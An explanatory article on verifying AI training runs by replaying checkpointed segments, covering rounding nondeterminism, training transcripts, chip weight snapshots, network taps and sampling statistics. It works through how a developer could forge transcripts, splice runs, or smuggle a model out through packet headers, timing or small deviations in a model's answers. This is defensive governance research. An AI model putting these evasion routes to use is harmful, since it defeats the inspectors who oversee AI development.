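# Verifying declared AI training runs by re-executing parts of them

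## What replay checks and why training can be repeated

Replay is a method for checking a claim about how someone trained an AI model. A developer or a state (the inspected party) declares the code and data that went into a training run, the computing it used and the model it produced. An inspector, which may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body, then re-executes short stretches of the run from saved intermediate copies of the model and compares the results with the declared ones. The technical papers call the inspected party the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

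Replay depends on training being a computation, which should give the same output when someone repeats it on the same inputs. This is only approximately true in practice because of how chips add numbers. Researchers have tested most of the method only in parts and on small models, and a complete inspection scheme exists only as a design.

### A training step

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are the weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. In each step the computer takes a batch of examples from the training data, runs them through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss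 would change if that weight moved. The last part of the step is the update:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far the weights move. For a language model, the examples are passages of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer at each point is the next token.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could repeat any step of the run. Training took 80,957 steps on 48 Nvidia H100 chips and used 400 billion tokens. For most of the run, each batch held about 4.7 million tokens.

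Large runs seldom use the plain update rule above. Common optimizers, such as Adam, also use running averages of past gradients, which add two numbers for every weight. These averages are the optimizer state, and the next update depends on them as well as on the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, therefore includes the optimizer state along with the weights in any checkpoint, a copy of the run's state saved at one moment of training. Developers already save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash.

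Training also uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Computers generate these numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting value, called the seed, so the same rule and seed produce the same sequence. Every random choice in the OPEN-1B run follows from the seed 42.

Training compute, the usual measure of a run's size, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that chips use for fractions. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a rule can set its limit in either unit. The speeds that Gensyn reports imply roughly 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for OPEN-1B. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which Shavit converts to about 3,600 days of work for a single H100.

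### The two parties

The European Union's AI Act, a domestic example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about two thousand times the OPEN-1B figure, and it puts extra duties on the developer. A company that had used twice the threshold would have a motive to declare a shorter run. The authorities can demand records and fine a company that falsifies them, but they still need a way to detect false records.

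When one state inspects another, the inspector has less power and more at stake. In one of Shavit's examples, two rivals might agree to limit the development of AI that writes cyberweapons on its own. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its own models in exchange. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent. Under them, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random because it gained the same assurance in return.

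In both settings Shavit assumes a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it expects to keep appearing compliant. The inspector therefore only has to make detection likely enough to deter cheating, rather than make cheating impossible, and it can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. But Shavit also allows for an adversary that would use more computing to forge a record than the real run had used.

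### One replay from start to finish

Suppose the inspected party has declared a run like OPEN-1B, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints is called a segment, and this run has about 810. A replay then goes as follows.

1. The inspected party commits to its record. The full record, or training transcript, holds everything needed to repeat the run: code, settings, seeds, the data in order and the checkpoints. At this stage the inspector receives only hashes of it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one bit gives a quite different string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The hash therefore fixes the record without revealing it.
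2. The inspector draws a segment at random, say the one from step 40,000 to step 40,100.
3. The inspected party produces the checkpoint for step 40,000 and the batches for the next 100 steps. The inspector hashes them, confirms that the hashes match the commitment, and loads the checkpoint.
4. The inspector's chips run the 100 steps on those batches in the declared order. That is about 470 million tokens of training, or 0.12% of the run.
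5. The inspector compares the resulting weights and optimizer state with the declared checkpoint for step 40,100. It may demand agreement in every bit, or it may accept a small difference as rounding noise.

The commitment has to come before the inspector draws a segment, because a party that knew which segment would be picked could prepare that one honestly and invent the rest. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that a customer has outsourced, the firm that did the training commits to the whole trajectory before anyone selects the parts to audit. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), whose paper *Proof-of-Learning* introduced the method, also ask for hashes of the data, because a cheat could otherwise invent a series of checkpoints and later look for a dataset that seemed to explain them.

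The inspector can replay any segment without redoing the training before it. Jia and colleagues describe training as a Markov process, meaning that the next weights depend only on the current state, the batch and the settings. The segments form a chain, since each checkpoint ends one and begins the next. If the declared procedure does not lead from the declared starting weights to the declared model, at least one segment must fail to replay. Whether the inspector finds that segment depends on how many it samples.

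Gensyn did something similar during its own OPEN-1B run. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and after each restart from a checkpoint, the team used hashes to compare the repeated steps with the earlier ones.

### Why the same run can give different results

Chips store each number with a limited number of digits and round whatever does not fit. In a toy format that keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each addition produces 100.4, which rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of addition changes the last digit even though neither the chip nor the programmer has made a mistake.

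Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Differences are usually far smaller. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 13.1628… and 0.2 in two orders and round the sums to a 16-bit format. The results are 23.390625 and 23.375, which are neighbouring values in that format.

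Training consists largely of long sums, and a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) splits each sum among many cores that work at once. If every core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first and can change from one run to the next. A different GPU model may also divide the sum differently. The gradient then differs in its last bits, so the next step starts from slightly different weights.

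Over a whole run these differences grow large. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier twice with the same starting weights and batch order, and the two sets of final weights were about 96% as far apart as those of two independently trained models. When they instead repeated single steps, each from the original run's own weights, the largest gap was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. They tested only two small image networks, but this contrast is the basic reason for replaying short segments. Each segment starts again from a declared checkpoint, so the noise has little time to build up.

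Larger models drift in behaviour as well as in their weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, retrained a billion-weight language model twice with the original seed, data order and starting weights. They then gave all three models the same safety training and tested which of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards) worked on each. The three models resembled one another barely more than models trained from different seeds do.

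Even a small change in how software adds up gradients can alter how a trained model behaves. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles and varied only how the software split each batch before adding up the gradients, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such settings, the model admitted failure in 19% to 85% of its failed attempts. When they repeated the run with the setting fixed, all five repeats were identical to the last bit.

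Software can prevent this drift by keeping the order of the sums constant. Rounding is not random, and Thinking Machines shows this with a matrix multiplication that gives identical bits a thousand times in a row on one GPU. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made training repeatable for its V4 model, for reasons unrelated to inspection. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), repeatable training makes it easier to trace hardware faults and sudden jumps in the loss, and the slowdown was minimal. *DASH* (2026), which speeds up one of the slower repeatable operations, describes such training as increasingly standard in industry. If that is right, many developers already have much of what an inspector would ask for, at least on their own machines. Bit-for-bit agreement between different kinds of chip is harder. OPEN-1B achieves it, but the run was about five times slower than ordinary training.

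### From ownership disputes to regulation

Jia and colleagues designed their method for model owners and customers rather than regulators. It was meant to settle who owns a model after someone has stolen or leaked it, and to let a customer check work outsourced to strangers' computers. An owner who has saved the checkpoints and a list of the data behind each one can show how training produced the final weights. A thief has only those weights, and Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from them to a plausible history would take at least as much computation as training. To save effort, their inspector replays the segments in which the weights moved most. Others soon found ways to forge such proofs, as both Shavit and Srivastava and colleagues note.

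Shavit applied the idea to rules on AI development, where the problem is harder. Unlike a thief, a developer that has broken a rule knows the true training history and can use it to construct a false one. The developer may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Shavit named the stricter requirement Proof-of-Training-Transcript and added a source of evidence outside the developer's control, records that the chips would keep. The paper leaves a provably secure and efficient version as an open problem. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, still classed these methods as needing research and development.

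### Rules that replay could help check

Replay gives the inspector grounds to trust the transcript, which the inspector then checks for violations. For a cap on compute, the inspector calculates the total from the model's size and the number of tokens. For a ban on certain data, such as working code for cyberattacks, the inspector can use software to search the committed dataset, while replay tests whether training used that dataset. If a rule limits the share of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens those that score well, the transcript shows which steps used it. Shavit adds combinations of these rules and rules about what the finished model can do, which the inspector can check by testing the final checkpoint.

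Verifying that a run followed such a rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an inspector may be able to prove that a run stayed under a limit on operations even if the limit is set at the wrong level.

Baker and colleagues also divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of AI chips were accurately described, and making sure that there were no undeclared uses. Replay serves the first. A developer could declare a lawful run, pass every replay of it, and train a forbidden model on undeclared chips. Power meters, one of the proposed tools for the second task, cannot confirm that the declared work really ran, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that it did and leaves that question to re-execution and related methods.

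## The training transcript and the records that tie it to the chips

Shavit defines the training transcript, the record that makes replay possible, as a set of three things:

T = {M, D, W}

- M is the metadata: the settings (such as the learning rate), the random seed, the loss function and anything else that someone would need to repeat the run.
- D is the training data, batch by batch, in the order in which the run used it.
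- W is the series of checkpoints that the run saved along the way.

Someone willing to repeat the entire run would need only M and D, because training would produce the checkpoints again, apart from rounding differences. W lets the inspector start in the middle of the run, but the inspected party has to store the whole series of checkpoints until the inspection is over, and one checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

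### What counts as proof

Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript consists of two procedures. R sets out how the inspected party must train and what it must report, and V is the inspector's check. The pair has to meet three conditions:

- Honest transcripts pass. If the inspected party followed R, V accepts the true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is a small rate of false alarms.
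- The check is affordable. V takes at most J of computing time.
- Forgery is expensive. No forger who starts from the true transcript and spends less than F of computing time can make a false one that V accepts with a probability above 1 − δ₂.

A transcript counts as false only if the forger has added or removed at least δ₃ training examples, or if its settings differ from the true ones by at least δ₄ on some agreed measure. An inspector who wants to catch 90% of forgeries that take little computation has to set δ₂ at 0.9. If a rule bans a small body of data, such as a collection of working cyberattacks, δ₃ has to be smaller than the number of examples in that collection. Otherwise a party could leave the banned files out of its transcript without the transcript counting as false.

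This is harder than proof-of-learning, which only had to stop a thief who lacked the true training history. A developer has the true transcript, so it can keep the harmless real checkpoints and falsify only the incriminating parts. It may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost, so F has to be well above the cost of training.

The inspector has two advantages in return. The inspected party must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the inspector will use, so the inspector can keep some tests secret. Shavit compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its ways of detecting nuclear activity. The inspector can also write R to prevent certain tricks. For example, a developer could otherwise report one long run as several short ones, each below a cap on compute and each starting from the weights where the last one stopped.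 Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. Anyone can then regenerate the starting weights and confirm that no earlier training went into them.

### Why a transcript is not enough

A transcript that replays perfectly shows that the declared procedure produces the declared model, but not that the inspected party's chips ran that procedure at the declared time. A company could train something else this year and present an honest transcript of an old, lawful run as its account of the work. Because the inspected party creates and stores the whole transcript, the inspector needs evidence from the time of the run that the inspected party could not make up afterwards. Researchers have proposed two main sources for this evidence, the chips' memory and the data centre's cables.

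### Snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips. Each chip holds a shard of millions or billions of numbers and updates it after every training step, so the shard reflects all the training so far. Shavit proposes to record the shard as follows.

1. At a random moment, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) briefly halts the chip. The moment has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the inspected party could swap in false weights just before it.
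2. The firmware copies the shard to ordinary storage, which the inspected party controls, and computes a hash of it. This copy is the weight snapshot.
3. The firmware puts the hash out of the inspected party's reach. It either writes the hash to a part of the chip's memory that only firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. In the second case the chip stays halted until the server confirms receipt.
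4. The inspected party periodically reports these hashes, and with each one a hashed transcript of the run that produced the snapshot.
5. The inspector picks some chips at random, in numbers that depend on the size of the run to be caught. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the hashes on it and looks for signs of tampering.
6. On a trusted cluster, which both sides accept for confidential work, the inspected party supplies the snapshot and the relevant part of the transcript. The cluster confirms that both match their hashes, replays the training from a declared checkpoint up to the snapshot, and compares the matching slice of the result with the snapshot.

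The last step still works if rounding makes the replay differ slightly. The hash is used only to prove that the stored snapshot is genuine. The inspector then compares the weights directly and can allow a tolerance, because a hash cannot show whether two sets of weights are nearly equal.

One shard can stand for a whole run because it is very unlikely to arise in any other way. Even if each weight could take only two values, a shard of a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible states. A forger might try to invent a different model that contains the same shard. Shavit argues, from intuition rather than proof, that this should be about as hard as forging a transcript in general, because the invented layers would also need a believable training history and would have to feed the shard exactly the right inputs.

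The snapshots don't need to be frequent. Shavit's calculations assume one per chip every ten days, which would still give about 100 a day for a run on 1,000 chips. Each snapshot delays training somewhat, because chips that train together may all have to wait while one is halted.

Several practical problems remain unsolved. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, but different programs store them in different places. Data-centre chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to tell that work from training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt, and the inspector could verify only the rest. The inspected party would also have to keep transcripts of its minor experiments, because an inspector cannot tell from a single shard how large a run it came from.

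### Hashes of a cluster's traffic

The second source of evidence comes from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable and require no changes to the chips. Stock exchanges already use them to keep complete records of trading. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes putting taps on every link into or out of a group of AI chips. The taps hash all the traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The inspected party keeps the traffic itself and a manifest listing which hashes belong to which piece of work.

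Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The inspected party must bring the matching traffic, and the details needed to repeat the work behind it, to an isolated audit room. Computers there hash the traffic, reassemble the files in it and re-execute the declared work. Cankaya treats three kinds of failure differently. If the traffic is missing or does not match its hash, the inspected party has failed outright. If the re-execution gives a different result, the declaration may be false or there may be a technical fault, so an investigation follows. If the two sides' computers in the audit room produce different results from each other, they release no result, and the mismatch has to be investigated.

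*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for such a tap. The device sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, which hashing alone would not prevent. The sender can freely choose some of the port numbers and counters in each packet's header and could hide a message in them, so the device overwrites those values with random numbers. To generate these, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The device also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot send signals through their timing.

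The inspected party worries that the tap might leak its secrets. A glass-fibre splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the party a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspector, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Each hash must also cover enough text that the inspector can't work out the contents by guessing. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for a larger group of packets.

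Nobody has built this device. A simulation in Python handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built header-rewriting devices that reach such speeds, but those were designed for networks in which one party trusts the device. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering users' requests at full capacity, the inspected party would have to store an estimated 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost an estimated €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and packaging the data more efficiently could greatly reduce the volume.

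The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. Because of rounding differences, an inspector who re-executes the model has to tolerate occasional deviations in the text, and a cheating operator could encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits per token, based on earlier measurements with a 30-billion-weight model. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could in the worst case smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. An operator could train a forbidden model inside the perimeter and send it out hidden in replies to customers. Software that makes the answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap.

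### Why training is harder to tap

The design by Cankaya and colleagues assumes a data centre that serves users, where the prompts and answers crossing the outward link give a good record of the work. Training leaves much less of a trace on that link. Data goes in, and perhaps weeks later a model comes out. In between, groups of chips each process part of a batch and exchange gradients at every step over internal links that are far faster than the outward one.

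Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the traffic and the cost of taps at different points for an example unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs.

| Link | What passes over it | Traffic per unit | Cost of taps, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the outside world | prompts, answers, commands | under 1 gigabit per second | under 0.01% |
| To storage | training data, checkpoints | about 3,000 gigabits per second of tap capacity | 0.3–0.5% |
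| Between units | gradients | about 205,000 gigabits per second | about 0.2%, for random samples only |

The storage links look like the best value for checking a transcript. They carry the training data (D) and the checkpoints (W), and Cankaya thinks taps could hash all of this traffic. But a cluster can load a dataset without training on it, so the inspector needs either weight snapshots or gradients to show that the chips used the data.

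No one could record all the gradients, so Cankaya suggests sampling them. Every link between units would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one link at a time, at random, to a processor that captures its traffic. Equipment that samples 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million. A captured gradient depends on the weights and the batch at that step, so the inspector can replay the step from a declared checkpoint and compare. Keeping only hashes of the gradients would work badly, because the inspected party cannot store all its gradients and would have to regenerate them, and a difference in the last bit would change the hash. The equipment might therefore have to keep the sampled gradients themselves. They would then be a counterpart to Shavit's weight snapshots, but also a greater risk to the inspected party's secrets.

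Such taps would miss some traffic. Within a rack, chips often communicate over copper cables, which a glass splitter cannot tap. A device that could tap them would add delay and need the manufacturer's help. Google links more than 9,000 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, into a single pod, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

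### Installation, tampering and trust in the chipmaker

Taps are easier to add to existing data centres than Shavit's firmware, which needs chips that run only signed firmware and can prove which version they are running. By 2023, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without these features. Some of the required parts now exist. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes today's on-chip security features as a patchwork that engineers could extend to a whole data centre. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. That seems realistic for the outward link, but inside a training cluster, installers might first have to replace the optical equipment on many links, at around 1% of the data centre's cost.

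Both kinds of evidence depend on physical security. The inspected party keeps the chips in its own building, and a skilled attacker with unlimited access can defeat a chip's protections. Shavit accepts this and relies on inspectors to detect the tampering afterwards, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. A tap is useless if the operator can run another cable past it or send data out by radio, so the inspector has to watch the whole building for as long as the chips are running.

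The chipmaker's role is a deeper difference. The chipmaker writes the firmware, and the scheme works only if the company refuses to sign versions that don't log snapshots and stops owners from going back to older versions. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. But the inspector has to trust the chipmaker. If the chipmaker and the inspected party answer to the same government, they could agree on a hidden switch that turns the logging off. Shavit suggests open chip designs that outsiders can examine, but leaves the wider problem of supply-chain sabotage unsolved.

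Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have hidden malicious circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Three decades of work on shared electronics for nuclear inspections have produced only very simple devices. In the tap designs, each side therefore uses its own processors and checks the output of the other side's, and both sides need to approve only the simple optical parts.

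A national regulator that trusts the chipmaker would probably get more from weight snapshots, which show directly what a chip was training. Rival states would find taps easier to accept, but the cheapest taps reveal the least about training.

### Committing before training starts

Both kinds of evidence become stronger if the inspected party commits to part of its transcript in advance. Before the first training step, it hashes the settings (M) and the ordered data (D), and the chip's firmware logs the hash. The log then shows that this commitment came before every snapshot of the run.

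Without this rule, a cheat could train the forbidden model, see which weights the snapshots caught, and then have months to search for harmless-looking data and settings that seem to lead to those weights. The rule forces it to choose its false data and settings before any snapshot exists. It cannot fit them to the snapshots because it does not yet know what weights the real run will produce or when the firmware will record them.

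An early commitment also limits honest developers. A developer that wants to change its data or learning rate partway through training would presumably have to file a new commitment for the remaining steps, and the inspector would need to confirm that it did so before those steps ran. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data as it learns, and Shavit sees no obvious way to commit to that data in advance.

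## How much of a run must be replayed

Once the inspected party has committed to its transcript, the inspector must decide how many segments to replay. Replaying all of them would take as much computing as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing for its audits as every AI developer combined. The inspector can replay a sample instead, because one failed replay is enough to put the whole transcript in doubt.

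### The chance of catching a false segment

Let f be the share of segments that are false, in the sense that they would fail a replay. A segment drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. If the inspector makes n independent draws, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Solving for n gives the number of draws needed for a chosen chance P:

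n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − f)

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, the inspector must replay about 3/f randomly chosen segments, where f is the fraction of segments that are false. That means 29 segments if 10% are false, 299 if 1% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are false.

| Segments replayed | False share caught with 95% probability | Chance of catching a 1% falsification | Chance of catching a 0.1% falsification |
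|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | almost 100% | 95% |

The second column also shows what the inspector can conclude if no replay fails. After 300 such replays, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the run is false.

The formula does not include the size of the run, so replaying 300 segments gives about the same assurance for a run of 10,000 segments as for a run of a million, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. But if a developer trains on ten times as many chips and saves checkpoints equally often, each segment contains ten times as much computing, and so the sample does too. The assurance also concerns a share of the run, such as 1%, which is more computing in a larger run.

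The formula allows the inspector to draw the same segment twice, which would be a waste. If the run has N segments, k of them false, and the inspector never repeats a draw, the chance becomes

P = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is slightly higher, because each genuine segment the inspector replays raises the share of false ones among the rest. The difference only matters when the sample is a large part of the run. If just one segment is false, the expression simplifies to n/N, so the chance of catching it equals the share of the run replayed.

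### A worked example

Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days and completes a step every 10 seconds, or 864,000 steps. If it saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, about every 2.8 hours, the checkpoints divide it into 864 segments. An inspector who replays 30 of them repeats 3.5% of the run. That work would occupy about 3,500 similar chips for 100 days, if so few chips could run the model efficiently.

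If a tenth of the segments are false, the inspector catches at least one about 96% of the time. If 1% are false, which is about nine segments, the chance falls to roughly a quarter. To raise it to 95%, the inspector would have to replay about 244 segments, or 28% of the run. If only one segment is false, the chance that it is among the 30 replayed is 3.5%.

If a covert adversary simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, a 3.5% chance of detection deters it only if the loss from getting caught is about 28 times the gain from successful cheating. At 26%, the loss has to be about three times the gain. At 96%, a loss much smaller than the gain is enough.

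A single segment of this run also takes a lot of computation. At Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100, it contains 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Chips run below full speed in real training, but even at a third of full speed, one segment would match GPT-3's training compute. A sample that covers a large percentage of the segments could therefore still miss a violation that a regulator cares about.

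### Shorter segments

Placing checkpoints closer together gives the inspector more draws for the same amount of computing. In the table below, the inspector always replays 3.5% of the example run, and a cheat has falsified 1,000 consecutive steps, for instance by training on banned data and declaring other data.

| Checkpoint every | Segments in the run | Segments replayed | Chance of catching the false stretch | Storage for checkpoints |
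|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 864 | 30 | 3.5% | 12 petabytes |
| 100 steps | 8,640 | 300 | 30% | 121 petabytes |
| 10 steps | 86,400 | 3,000 | 97% | 1,210 petabytes |
| 1 step | 864,000 | 30,000 | almost 100% | 12,100 petabytes |

Shorter segments help only against cheating that needs many false steps. However short the segments are, a forger who joins pieces of two genuine runs may need only one false segment, at the join. The chance of catching that segment is still 3.5%, the share of the run that the inspector replays.

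The storage column is based on a model with a trillion weights. Training software commonly keeps each weight as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes. The Adam optimizer's two running averages take another eight, and many runs also keep a 16-bit working copy of the weight, which takes two. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes per checkpoint, and 864 checkpoints take about 12 petabytes. Jia and colleagues calculate storage the same way, as the number of steps divided by the number of steps between checkpoints, times the size of one checkpoint.

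Disks for 12 petabytes would cost around €200,000 at the price Cankaya and colleagues assumed for storing network traffic, which is little compared with the cost of 100,000 AI chips. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would raise the storage cost to about €2 million. Saving one at every step would cost over €200 million and require the cluster to write 1.4 terabytes per second throughout the run.

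Checking a single step does not require storing every step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a customer who gives the same training job to two firms and gets back two different models. The firms save checkpoints at wide intervals, and the customer compares the hashes to find the interval in which the two runs diverged. Both firms then re-run that interval with closer checkpoints, and they repeat the process until only one step is in dispute. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a firm re-runs less than 6% of the training. With 100, it re-runs under 1.1%, but its storage for a model with eight billion weights rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

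An inspector could adapt this by having the inspected party hash its full state after every step and commit to all the hashes, but store only every thousandth state. When the inspector drew a step at random, the party would rebuild the preceding state from the nearest earlier checkpoint and show that it matched the committed hash. The inspector would then replay one step instead of 1,000. Thirty such replays would take five minutes on the original cluster, and they would catch a cheat who had falsified a tenth of the steps as often as replaying 30 full segments would.

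Much of the work moves to the inspected party, which would have to re-run about 500 steps for each draw. That amounts to 1.7% of the run for 30 draws and about 72% for 3,000 draws, many of which would fall between the same two stored checkpoints. The scheme also requires training to be repeatable to the last bit, and hashing takes time. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an eight-billion-weight model on an Apple M3 processor. In a large cluster, each chip could hash its own part, and Shavit expects this to add little overhead if the AI chips do the hashing themselves.

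### Where a cheat would put the false segments

Random sampling works equally well wherever the false segments lie in the run. Only their number matters, so a cheat has a reason to pack all the false steps into as few segments as possible. One false step is enough to make a segment fail an exact comparison, so 1,000 false steps scattered over the example run could make hundreds of segments fail, while the same steps in a row would affect only one or two.

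The inspector can be more likely to catch long false stretches, without replaying more segments, by dividing the run into 30 blocks of 28 or 29 segments and drawing one segment from each. A false stretch of 57 segments must cover at least one whole block, so the inspector is certain to hit it, whereas 30 draws from the run as a whole would miss it about one time in eight. A single false segment still has only about one chance in 29 of being drawn.

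The formulas also take for granted that every false segment fails when the inspector replays it. If it fails only with probability q, the chance of detection drops to

P = 1 − (1 − fq)^n

If replay exposes a falsified segment only half the time (q = 0.5), an inspector who draws 30 segments has a 79% chance of catching a run in which 10% of segments are falsified, instead of 96%. The inspector can make up for this by drawing twice as many segments. But if the forger has found a method that always passes replay, q is zero and no sample is large enough.

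These checks fail if the inspected party can predict which segments will be drawn. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for paying strangers to train models. To prevent prediction, the inspector draws segments using its own secret, which is unrelated to the training run's seed. Rival states might want a draw that neither side can control, because the inspected party could suspect the inspector of picking the segments that reveal the most about the inspected party's methods. The two sides could generate the random numbers jointly, as in the network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed. Shavit's weight snapshots are another option because their timing is already random.

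The inspected party must also produce every checkpoint the inspector asks for. Otherwise, a party that cheated could withhold the checkpoints that would expose it and blame a damaged disk. The inspector therefore has to treat a missing checkpoint at least as seriously as a failed replay.

A developer that repeats a small cheat is more likely to be caught. If it falsifies one segment in each of 20 runs like the example, it has about a 50% chance of being caught at least once.

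### Random or targeted sampling

Jia and colleagues had their inspector replay the segments with the largest weight changes rather than segments chosen at random. Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so they expected the errors in a forgery to show up where the movement was large. This choice makes sense against a thief who does not know the model's true training history.

Selecting the segments with the largest changes fails against a cheat who knows the rule. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the original proposal, found that these segments are not a representative sample and that a forger can control which ones the inspector selects. Zhao and colleagues see this as a general weakness of any fixed test for suspicion, because a cheat can design its forgery around the test.

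Targeted sampling still helps catch a forgery with only one false segment, which random sampling is most likely to miss. If a forger joins two unrelated runs, the weights may change far more at the join than in any neighbouring segment, and the inspector can measure that change from the checkpoints without training anything. Choi and colleagues apply tests like this, which need little computing, to every segment and replay only a few. One of their tests uses the tendency of a model to do unusually well for a while on data it has just seen. The inspector runs a small sample of each segment's data through the checkpoints before and after the segment and looks for that improvement. In experiments on small language models, their checks added as little as 1.3% to the computing used for training.

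It is probably best to run tests that need little compute on every segment, replay the segments that look odd, and also replay a fixed number chosen at random so that a forger can't predict which ones. Even so, Choi and colleagues expect any efficient check to miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few examples. An inspector could therefore use this method to enforce a cap on compute much more easily than a ban on training on a few files.

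Zhao and colleagues instead argue that the inspector can ignore small cheats that are unprofitable. In the simplest case of their model, a trainer earns a reward R for a job that costs M to do honestly, and R is larger than M. The inspector replays one random segment and withholds the reward if that segment is false. A trainer who skips a share f of the work saves f × M but loses f × R in expected reward, so skipping is never profitable. When several trainers race for the reward, the inspector has to replay more, but Zhao and colleagues still put the extra computing at no more than a tenth of the computing used for training.

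This reasoning suits a customer who fears paying for work that nobody did. It applies poorly to regulation, where a small violation can bring a large gain. A state that hides one segment of training on cyberattack code may gain almost as much as a state that hides ten.

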